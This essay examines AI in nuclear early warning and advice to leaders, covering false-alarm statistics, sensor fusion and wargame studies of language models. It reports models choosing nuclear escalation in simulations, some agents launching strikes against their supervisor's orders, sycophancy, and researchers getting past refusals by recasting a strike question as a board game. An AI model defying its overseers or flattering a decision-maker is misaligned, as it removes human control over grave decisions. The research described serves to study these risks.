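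### From bright spots to a warning

Infrared satellites pick up many bright things that are not missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) reports that a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command lists the aurora, solar glare and interference. Software links the bright spots in successive images into tracks, and the system's operators need to know which tracks could be missiles.

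An early-warning classifier learns from past tracks that analysts have labelled real or false, using features such as speed and altitude. It then scores each new track, and a threshold determines which scores raise an alert. According to Strategic Command's instruction, the balance between detection and false reports can be adjusted, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

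A model could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, as Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Current systems do this with fixed rules, but a learned model might work better when cloud or an odd viewing angle distorts the signature. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research system that gives analysts a classifier, a filter for false data and a tool for finding similar past tracks. The system relies on people to recognise unusual situations in which the same data means something different.

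The most ambitious use is fusion, combining data from several sensors. Separate programs can analyze each sensor's data before anyone compares the results, or one model can analyze all the measurements together and produce a single result. Pooling the measurements makes the system less sensitive to noise in any one sensor and keeps it working if one fails, but it can make it hard to tell which sensor's data led to the result.

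### Two American programmes

The best-documented project is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for the US Space Force. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official account, reports that staff tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real one. At that rate, operators would still see about 1,300 false tracks a month.

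The trial is weaker evidence about missed missiles than it seems, because none of the tracks came from a nuclear attack and the Space Force did not publish how many were real. If the mix matched daily operations, only about 83 were. A system that missed none of 83 could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a miss rate as high as 3.5 per cent. If half the tracks were real, that upper limit would be below 1 in 10,000.

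Descriptions of the software also differ on whether operators would still see doubtful tracks. Sodders writes that it would reduce the number of false events that operators see, but John Stengel of Northrop told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that it would flag a doubtful track and still show it. Filtering out such tracks saves more work, but it could remove a real missile from the screen, whereas flagging them leaves operators able to catch the software's mistake.

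Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software would enter operational use in 2025. Public accounts do not make clear whether it did. Demand for such tools will probably grow because, according to Stengel, more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Engineers would also have to retrain the software as other countries changed their missiles.

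The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, wants to go much further. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a DIU call for bids that closed on 24 September 2026, asks for software that fuses radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score, and the software would have to show its reasoning and where its data came from. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a process that a person supervises, or to "automated workflows".

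The call does not mention nuclear weapons. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the project as an aid to missile defence, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. A role in nuclear warning is an inference, but a plausible one, because missile defence and nuclear warning share some sensors. According to Hayes, upgraded radars in Greenland, California and Britain serve both missile defence and warning of an attack on North America.

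Moving software from one job to the other would be risky. According to Strategic Command's instruction, commanders facing short-range missiles accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because troops have little time to take cover or respond. Under the same instruction, there is "little room for error" in warning of a nuclear attack on the homeland. A model whose threshold suits the first job would raise far too many false alarms in the second.

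### How much an alarm proves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A satellite system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Today it reports an attack.

The chance that the attack is real depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the prior *p*, which is the chance of an attack before anyone takes the alarm into account. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

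*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = (0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) = about 1 per cent.

Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, nearly all of which the satellites would detect, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

Suppose a radar with the same error rates is added. If its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, it will repeat only one of the 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm from both is about 99 per cent likely to be real. If it repeats 10 per cent of the satellites' false alarms, or 1,000 of them, an alarm from both is only about 9 per cent likely to be real.

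In a crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000 per day. The satellite alarm alone would then be about 91 per cent likely to be real.

| Prior chance of attack | Evidence | Real attacks in 100 million days | False alarms in 100 million days | Chance the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Satellite alarm only | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Alarms from satellites and an independent radar | 100 | 1 | 99% |
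| 1 in 1,000,000 | Alarms from satellites and a radar that repeats 10% of their false alarms | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Satellite alarm only | 100,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Satellite alarm, but an independent radar finds nothing | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

### Independence matters more than accuracy

To reach 99 per cent without the radar on an ordinary day, the satellite system would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 million, 10,000 times lower. A tenfold reduction would get it only to 9 per cent.

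AI could reduce each sensor's false alarms yet make an alarm from both less reliable. Suppose new software cuts the false-alarm rate of both the satellites and the radar to 1 day in 100,000, but because they share it, the radar repeats 10 per cent of the satellites' false alarms. Both would then give a false alarm together on 1 day in a million, compared with 1 in 100 million before. An alarm from both would be only 50 per cent likely to be real, down from 99 per cent. Tests of each sensor separately would not detect these shared errors.

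The last row of the table shows that, in a crisis, the chance of a real attack falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent if the radar detects nothing. Officers who saw only a fused score might not know that the radar had detected nothing. The lack of a radar detection counts as evidence only once the missiles should be in the radar's view, which takes at least ten minutes on Blair's timeline. A high score at minute four would therefore rest mostly on satellite data, however many sensors fed the model.

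Some shared software is less worrying. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a new American ground system that will process data from both the current infrared satellites and their successors. These satellites all detect heat, so they never counted as separate sources under the US two-source rule. A model that processed both satellite and radar data would threaten that rule more, even if the United States still formally complied with it.

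Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, see this risk in China, which now has both warning satellites and large radars. Several studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military use machine learning to combine data from different sensors into a single assessment. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a two-source rule, but concede that secrecy makes this hard to judge. These studies show what interests researchers, which may differ from the procedures duty officers must follow.

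Even fully independent sensors can mislead. A test missile is hot and solid, so satellites and radar will both correctly detect its launch. Sensors can help by showing where the missile is heading, but not why someone fired it. Agahi notes that AI may detect launches well and still lack the political and military context to judge whether one is a threat.

### The prior is a political judgement

In the example, the same sensor data imply a 1 per cent chance of a real attack on an ordinary day and a 91 per cent chance in a crisis. The difference comes entirely from a judgement about what a rival's leaders intend. Nobody can base that judgement on the frequency of past attacks, because there have been none, and two sensible advisers' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand.

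Their disagreement would matter much less if there were also an independent radar. An alarm from both sensors would be about 99 per cent likely to be real on an ordinary day and more than 99.9 per cent likely in a crisis. With one sensor, or with two that tend to make the same errors, the decision depends heavily on a guess about intentions.

Software that fuses intelligence reports with sensor data, as DIU wants, could hide a guess about intentions in its confidence score. If the model has already raised its score because tensions are high, and the president then gives the warning extra weight for the same reason, those tensions count twice. The score would be safer if it reflected only the sensor data and left intentions for people to debate and judge.

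### Does AI buy time?

Supporters' other main argument is that AI could save time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that faster analysis could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. On Blair's timeline, instant analysis could save at most about three minutes, the time warning teams take to assess the satellite data. That would be a large gain for a president who would otherwise have seven minutes to decide, but radars still could not detect the missiles until they rose into view.

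But a state could use the minutes AI saves to launch faster. It might bring its launch deadline forward, or adopt launch on warning where that had seemed impossible. A missile would take about seven minutes to fly between Islamabad and New Delhi. If AI saved three of those minutes, a government might believe it could launch before the missile landed, and its leader would then have only a few minutes to make a decision that previously could have waited.

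Participants at the 2025 workshop also worried that AI analysis might encourage quicker decisions. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warns that AI in conventional forces could also shorten the time available for decisions. According to SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), Russian and American participants at an earlier workshop in Beijing thought that machines could give people more time to check data, but that relying on machines too much could lead to rash action. These views are compatible, since software can save time but a government's war plans determine who gets to use that time.

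The workshop's participants pointed out that there are other ways to gain time. Giving up launch on warning would gain hours, compared with the three minutes an AI warning system might save. It would need no new software, but it would risk losing the silo-based missiles.

### Scarce data and deception

A model can learn from missile tests what a missile looks like, but it can't learn from them how a rival would start a nuclear war. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that Chinese experts also worry about the shortage of good training data. Some warn that an enemy who understood how a model weighed evidence could mislead it by selectively hiding and displaying information.

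An enemy planning a real attack might try to make its missiles resemble the clutter that a filter discards. A third party might fake an attack to start a war between two rivals. Either deception would be harder if separate software processed the satellite and radar data, because it would have to work on both programs.

Fusing intelligence with sensor data creates another way for false information to affect a warning assessment. Chinese experts imagine someone leaking a fake video of a rival's leaders to an intelligence agency. In a fused system, the video might raise the score for an ambiguous track. If the systems were separate, analysts might still believe the video, but it could not change what the radar reported. Shanahan warns more generally that errors could spread between linked systems, and that small errors could have large effects.

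### Why some Chinese writers fear a missed attack more

*Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy in military systems. According to Richter and Tom's summary, the writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with preventing missed attacks.

China's situation makes that fear understandable. Its government promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having weapons left after an attack. China has six missile submarines to America's 14, and Chinese experts consider them noisy and easy to find in the shallow South China Sea. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Chinese report on fears that American AI would help find mobile missile launchers on land. Stealthy or very fast conventional weapons might then destroy much of the force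 before anyone raised an alarm, and missile defences might intercept the remaining missiles. A Chinese participant at the Beijing workshop worried that China's second strike would become a "third strike", with no chance to retaliate between successive attacks.

A simple comparison shows how this affects the choice of threshold. Let *F* be the harm from launching on a false alarm and *M* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Launching looks better once the chance of a real attack exceeds

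*F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 99 per cent for a leader who thinks *F* is 99 times as bad as *M*, and 50 per cent for one who thinks they are equally bad. The crisis alarm from one sensor, at 91 per cent, would meet only the second leader's threshold. Secure submarines make *M* smaller, because a state that waits can still retaliate. The formula is crude, partly because retaliating may save nobody once deterrence has failed, but it explains why vulnerable states might accept more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues similarly expect states that fear for their second strike to tolerate riskier automation.

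Chinese policy seems to be moving towards faster response. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), published by CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, finds that the no-first-use policy continues but that interest has grown in "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese version of launch on warning. Richter and Tom add that a Chinese publication praised a missile-force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

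The 904 writings are weak evidence of what China's leaders think. Saalman called the review preliminary, and the writers' institutions included a fibre-optics laboratory and a tactical weapons division. Engineers whose job is to improve detection will naturally write about missed targets. Other Chinese writers do worry about false alarms. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that putting nuclear forces on higher readiness makes false alarms more likely, and researchers at the air force's early-warning academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites.

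The fear is not uniquely Chinese. Lowther and McGiffin worry about stealthy missiles reaching Washington undetected, and Su and colleagues suggest that fear of missing such a strike could drive states to adopt AI faster. Many Chinese writers hope AI will reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. It might, but someone still has to set the threshold for an alarm on even the best model engineers can build, and a state that fears missed attacks more than false alarms will set it low.

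### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful figure still missing is how often sensors make the same mistake after AI is added. Engineers could measure this much faster than the rate of false attack warnings. They could feed thousands of faults into the satellite data and count how often the radar also gave a wrong result. If about 3,000 faults produced no shared error, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the radar repeats fewer than 1 in 1,000. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower the two-sensor figure on an ordinary day from 99 to 91 per cent. The test would cover only faults that somebody had thought of, so a separate team should also try to deceive the system.

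To measure missed attacks, developers could leave every launch of one missile type out of the training data and then test whether the model recognises those launches. They should disclose the number of real launches in any trial, at least to independent reviewers with security clearance. The model should also be compared with other ways to spend the money, such as another radar or more analysts.

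Testing the argument about time requires different evidence. Exercises could show whether leaders who receive an earlier warning deliberate longer or simply decide sooner. A government's war plans would be stronger evidence. Leaders would gain time if the government installed faster warning software and kept its launch deadline unchanged. But if it made the deadline earlier or adopted launch on warning, better software could increase the danger even if it worked as intended.

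Until such evidence exists, the case is strongest for software that sorts clutter, leaves doubtful tracks visible and keeps satellite and radar assessments separate, used by a state that can safely wait before responding. The case for software that combines those assessments into one is much weaker, because the main danger is a shared error that testing each sensor separately would not find.

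## The disputed case of advice to decision-makers

Early-warning software helps establish whether an attack is under way. Decision-support software then helps the leader judge what the rival wants, what would follow from a limited strike, and which response looks best, but the leader still makes the choice.

Specialists disagree about whether to restrict the use of language models in national security. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that calls for restrictions are premature, because officials already use the models and simple instructions make them less aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares models with human experts in a simulated military crisis and advises against using the models in real crises.

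There is no public evidence that any leader has taken advice on nuclear use from a language model, but there is a documented way such advice could reach one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a Pentagon strategy for linking command systems across the armed forces, with AI analysing incoming data for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to connect NC3 to these systems. How much of the AI's analysis would reach a president deciding on nuclear use can only be inferred.

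### Four kinds of advice

| Kind of support | Example | Does it inform a nuclear decision? | Could the leader notice an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Reduces 40 reports to one page | Yes, if the page reaches the leader | Not from the page, but staff can compare it with the reports |
| Estimating intentions | Judges whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself | Yes, directly | Hardly ever |
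| Simulating outcomes | Plays out a limited strike 1,000 times | Yes in a crisis; arguable if planners ran it years earlier | Only by examining the assumptions |
| Generating or ranking options | Drafts five responses and puts one first | Yes, and it comes closest to deciding | Only if somebody drafts a separate list |

A summary influences a leader's decision less than other forms of advice do, but it can still mislead. Suppose 37 of 40 reports describe a rival moving missiles out of their bases, and the other three describe orders to bring them back on Friday. A summary that omits those three can be accurate in everything it states, but the leader who reads it can't tell that anything is missing. A staff officer with an hour to read all 40 reports could find the omission.

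An estimate of intentions is harder to check because no file contains the right answer. It can also matter more than the sensor data, as it did in the early-warning example.

Simulations leave things out through their assumptions. A leader who hears that a limited strike ended the war in 700 of 1,000 runs needs to know whether the simulated enemy could mistake that strike for the start of a larger one.

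Among forms of advice, a ranked list of options leaves the leader the least to do. Leaders cannot question an option that was left off the list. This is also true when human planners write the list, but a planner can explain which ideas the team rejected and why. A language model can also generate an explanation, but it may have little to do with how the model produced the list.

All four kinds inform a decision in the ordinary sense. But the American "informing and executing" promise covers only "critical" actions, so it might not cover a simulation run two years earlier that determined which options the president now has. An analyst who approves the one-page summary is in the loop, which formally keeps the promise, but the approval doesn't help the leader if the analyst has read only that page.

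### How often models choose nuclear weapons

Most of the evidence on how language models handle such questions comes from crisis games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, in which a single model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran ten games for each combination, 150 in all.

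GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear attacks made up between 0.13 and 0.21 per cent of actions. Because a game contained hundreds of actions, even GPT-3.5's low rate meant an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game from the neutral start. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained on human feedback, which teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. It chose nuclear attack about 7 per cent of the time, once with the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it." Nobody sells a model in that state, but Rivera and colleagues warn that safety training is fairly easy to remove.

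Those models are long obsolete, and tests of newer ones have not settled the matter. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 later models acting as autonomous agents. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some of the models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger. This is a good argument against giving a model launch authority, but it has less bearing on a model used as an adviser, which could not launch a strike itself.

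*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the study that made headlines, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of games, at least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use (strikes with battlefield weapons), and 76 per cent of games reached the level of threatening a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

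Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). There are three reasons to read the figures more cautiously.

Payne counts every action at or above a certain rung of the escalation ladder as tactical nuclear use, and threats of a strategic strike are on a higher rung. A player who went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would therefore seem to count as having used a nuclear weapon, even without firing one.

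The scoring also favoured escalation. The player on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a player who gained enough won outright. A concession could therefore only lose territory, which probably partly explains why no player made one. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model.

Then there were the accidents. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three rungs higher than the player intended. At 10 per cent, a game with 20 such actions would have at least one accident with probability

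1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated GPT-5.2's action beyond what it had chosen. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from that ratio and questions the design of the accident rule. GPT-5.2's own choices were already bad, though: a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. War on the Rocks is right that the paper is more careful than most of the headlines about it.

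Later in 2026 two studies asked models for recommendations instead of decisions, and their results could hardly be further apart.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional state on the last move of a ten-round contest. Only that state had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and launching always won. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 90 runs, including the 30 in which its side was already winning comfortably. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended one in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing, and never otherwise. Several models showed a kind of restraint by refusing to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the problem as a board game, which was enough to stop the refusals.

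Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 76 crisis scenarios to eight models and asked what a real nuclear-armed state should do. The five options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

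GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | What nuclear use could achieve | How often GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Play a leader for up to 40 turns | Territory, at the risk of retaliation | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play a leader until a fixed last turn | The same, plus a last chance to avoid defeat | 100% of games |
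| Touchent, in English | Advise on the last move | Certain victory without retaliation | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a course of action for a real state | Nothing, since nobody scored the result | Under 2% of answers |

These percentages are not fully comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons while a single question gives it one, and the figures for the games include the doubtful cases described above. These differences cannot explain the whole gap. The deadline games lasted 11 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in only 1 − 0.98¹¹ = 20 per cent of games. Most of the gap must come from what the researchers asked and what they rewarded, so none of these figures measures a model's general tendency to use nuclear weapons.

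### Fifty words of instruction

If the set-up matters this much, careful instructions might make a model a safer adviser. Elbaum and Panter tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, using the neutral version of the game that Rivera's team designed. They ran the game ten times for each change. Asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and the number of nuclear attacks to zero. Making the output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

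The improvement is real, but it comes from one small model, and a lower escalation score does not necessarily mean better advice. Elbaum and Panter's game, as they acknowledge, could not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well.

Instructions can also have the opposite effect to the one intended. When Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, it more often recommended firing on Chinese vessels, possibly because it gave more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. In Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 per cent of English runs in which its side was already winning. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent, while an instruction to do it all in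 Japanese gave 37 per cent. Officials would have no reason to expect the English instruction to have this effect.

So the people who write the instructions have a good deal of influence over the advice, and they may not know which way they are pushing it. A leader reading the advice would probably never see the instructions.

### From playing the leader to advising one

Rivera and colleagues distinguish between AI that acts and AI that advises, and consider advice safer because a person oversees it. They add that people may come to rely on the advice so heavily that the software in effect makes the decision. Their game cannot show whether this happens, because it involved no people. The two studies that asked for recommendations cannot show it either, because no leader received them. A president might well reject a recommendation to launch. Other experiments have examined how people respond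 to automated advice.

Some findings do carry over to an adviser, and instability is the most important. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when given a certain crisis. An official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. One who asks five times has a

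1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

chance of seeing it at least once, and an official who favoured a threat all along could simply keep asking and print the answer that agreed. Consistency would not make the advice good, however. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

The advice also varied by country. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of recommendations when the state was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues reasonably decline to call this bias, because states have different doctrines and some do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But a model that associates North Korea with nuclear threats might also interpret an ambiguous North Korean move as one, which would matter a great deal if it were used to estimate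 intentions.

In a crisis game set near Taiwan, Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by three GPT models, using 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up. The teams advised the president and had 21 possible actions over two moves, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and the newest model, GPT-4o, on 9. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the choices. A model that makes much the same choices for both is a poor guide to how a rival's leader would act. This failure may have been specific to the set-up, however. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) found that personalities changed how often war broke out in a different kind of game, with 20 runs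 for each pairing.

Newer models are better at this. The models in Payne's games forecast their opponents' moves fairly well but, worryingly, did worse when a deadline approached and the opponent's behaviour changed. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would order an all-out conventional effort, because GPT-5.2 had a record of not following through. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign. Human analysts make the same mistake, and a surprise attack is by definition one that past behaviour did not suggest. Even so, an adviser's excellent record in ordinary weeks does not show that it can recognise when an opponent is about to act differently.

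Only one of these studies had human experts play the same game as the models, and that game had no nuclear option. Nobody knows, therefore, how often real advisers would recommend a nuclear threat in the scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used. The rate could be below 8 per cent or above 22 per cent.

### Claimed benefits and likely harms

Supporters hope that AI would give leaders a wider choice. The eight unused concessions in Payne's games suggest that adding options to a list does not get a model to recommend them. Jensen and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they reran a sample of their questions and let the models reject all the listed options. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and lists drawn up in a hurry tend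 to lack responses of these kinds.

A wider choice helps only if the leader considers all of it. A ranked list encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one sees. If the model would have put a different option first on another run, the leader is anchoring on a partly random choice. A president with seven minutes has time for little more than the top of the list. The benefit is therefore easiest to get in peacetime, when planners can collect ideas from several runs, throw out the bad ones and test the rest.

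AI might also challenge groupthink, in which members of a close team stop raising objections, but the early evidence was discouraging. The players that Lamparth and colleagues simulated rarely disagreed, even when firmly instructed to discuss their differences. Lamparth and colleagues called this "farcical harmony" and expected more capable models to do better. Models can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with their users, so a leader who asks for reasons to strike will get them. This tendency can arise because developers train models on human ratings, and people like to hear that they are right.

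Sycophancy is not inevitable. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised on a vice-president's plans for a business investment. When the vice-president wanted to put more money into a failing investment, the model backed the plan in none of 500 cases. That result is impressive, but it may not carry over to nuclear crises, which are very different from business decisions, and textbooks often warn against adding money to failing investments. A better reason for optimism is that models differ from one another. In the nuclear escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. A staff that consulted several models would hear some real disagreement, but if everybody used the same model, the staff might hear less disagreement than it does now.

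The third benefit is speed. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, lists the usual claims that models could process more information than people, decide faster and help key officials communicate. Quick access to facts would be valuable when a president asks how many submarines are at sea or what a rival said in the last crisis. But models sometimes invent facts, and an invented answer reads as fluently as a correct one. Models also leave things out, which is harder to catch. A tool that finds the original document and shows the relevant passage avoids much of this, because an aide can read the passage. If the tool gives only its own answer, the aide saves a minute but has no source to check it against.

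RSIS raises the more basic objection that deterrence depends on understanding human psychology, while machine learning relies on rational thinking alone. The transcripts don't support so sharp a contrast. Payne's models wrote at length about bluffing, reputation and an opponent's fear of looking weak. Touchent found that in English runs where Claude Sonnet's side was already winning, the model recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 answers that used moral language and 11 of the 17 that did not. The models may still lack fear. Payne suggests that Kennedy and Khrushchev stepped back in 1962 partly because they were frightened, and a model can describe fear without having any reason to slow down.

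Fast advice can do harm even when it is accurate. Elbaum and Panter, who favour using these tools, note that crises often require leaders to slow things down so that calmer judgement can prevail. If a polished memo with a recommendation arrives ten seconds after the warning, the people in the conference may feel that the thinking has already been done.

A deadline may also change the advice. GPT-5.2 was cautious in Payne's open-ended games but used or threatened nuclear weapons on a large scale when time was running out. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. But an aide asking a model for help during a suspected missile attack would naturally mention that the president had seven minutes left, and developers who had tested the model only on questions without a deadline would not know how it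 would respond.

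## How people use and misuse automated advice

A model's recommendation to launch is dangerous only if somebody follows it. Psychologists have studied how people treat automated advice for decades, mostly in cockpits and hospitals, and their work distinguishes four patterns:

- *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, against other available evidence.
- *Complacency* is checking a machine too rarely because it has usually been right.
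- *Distrust of algorithms*, or algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative.
- *Calibrated reliance* is following automated advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Suppose a warning screen shows a missile but the radar next to it shows nothing. An officer who sees the empty radar and still reports an attack shows automation bias. An officer who never checks the radar because the screen has been right all year is complacent. An officer who would dismiss the warning even if the radar confirmed it distrusts the software.

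A single decision can't show which pattern of reliance a person follows. Petrov was right to reject the alarm of 1983, but an officer who rejected every alarm would have been right too. Researchers need both true and false alarms to measure calibrated reliance, and all nuclear attack warnings so far have been false.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong prompt, and an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes both, but also uses "automation bias" to mean the growth in people's share of all errors as automation spreads. That growth can happen without any bias. If equipment causes 60 of every 100 accidents and people cause 40, and automation prevents 50 of the equipment failures, the human share rises from 40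 to 80 per cent although nobody has become more careless.

### Two errors in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured both errors in 80 students doing simulated flight tasks that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that indicated when a gauge needed attention and what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

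In one experiment, students with an automated aid caught 59 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while students without an aid caught 97 per cent. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

These figures imply a high standard for the aid. Suppose it flags a share *r* of all problems and people respond to every prompt. They then catch

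*r* + 0.59(1 − *r*)

of the problems, which reaches the unaided 97 per cent only when *r* is about 93 per cent. An aid that flagged nine problems in ten would leave these students worse off than having none. The sum assumes that people check no more carefully when they know an aid is mediocre, which may be too pessimistic.

Airline pilots made mistakes similar to those of students with no flying experience. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, many of them remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. In a warning conference, an officer with a false memory of this kind could sincerely tell the president that a second source had confirmed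 the attack.

### Distrust, and whether people improve on machines

People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment that tested for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion, which might be wrong, from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Some of these advisers were described as more competent than others.

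In a survey of the public, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. If officials resemble the public, the most worrying group is those who have used AI enough to like it but not enough to have seen it fail. The findings may not apply to officials, however, because the respondents were members of the public and no real aircraft were at risk.

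Adding a person to an automated system does not reliably improve the result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

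A person who reviews accurate software's assessments can make the results less accurate. Suppose software gets 90 of 100 warning assessments right. An officer accepts 81 of the 90 correct assessments and overrules 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Together they are right 85 times, five fewer than the software alone.

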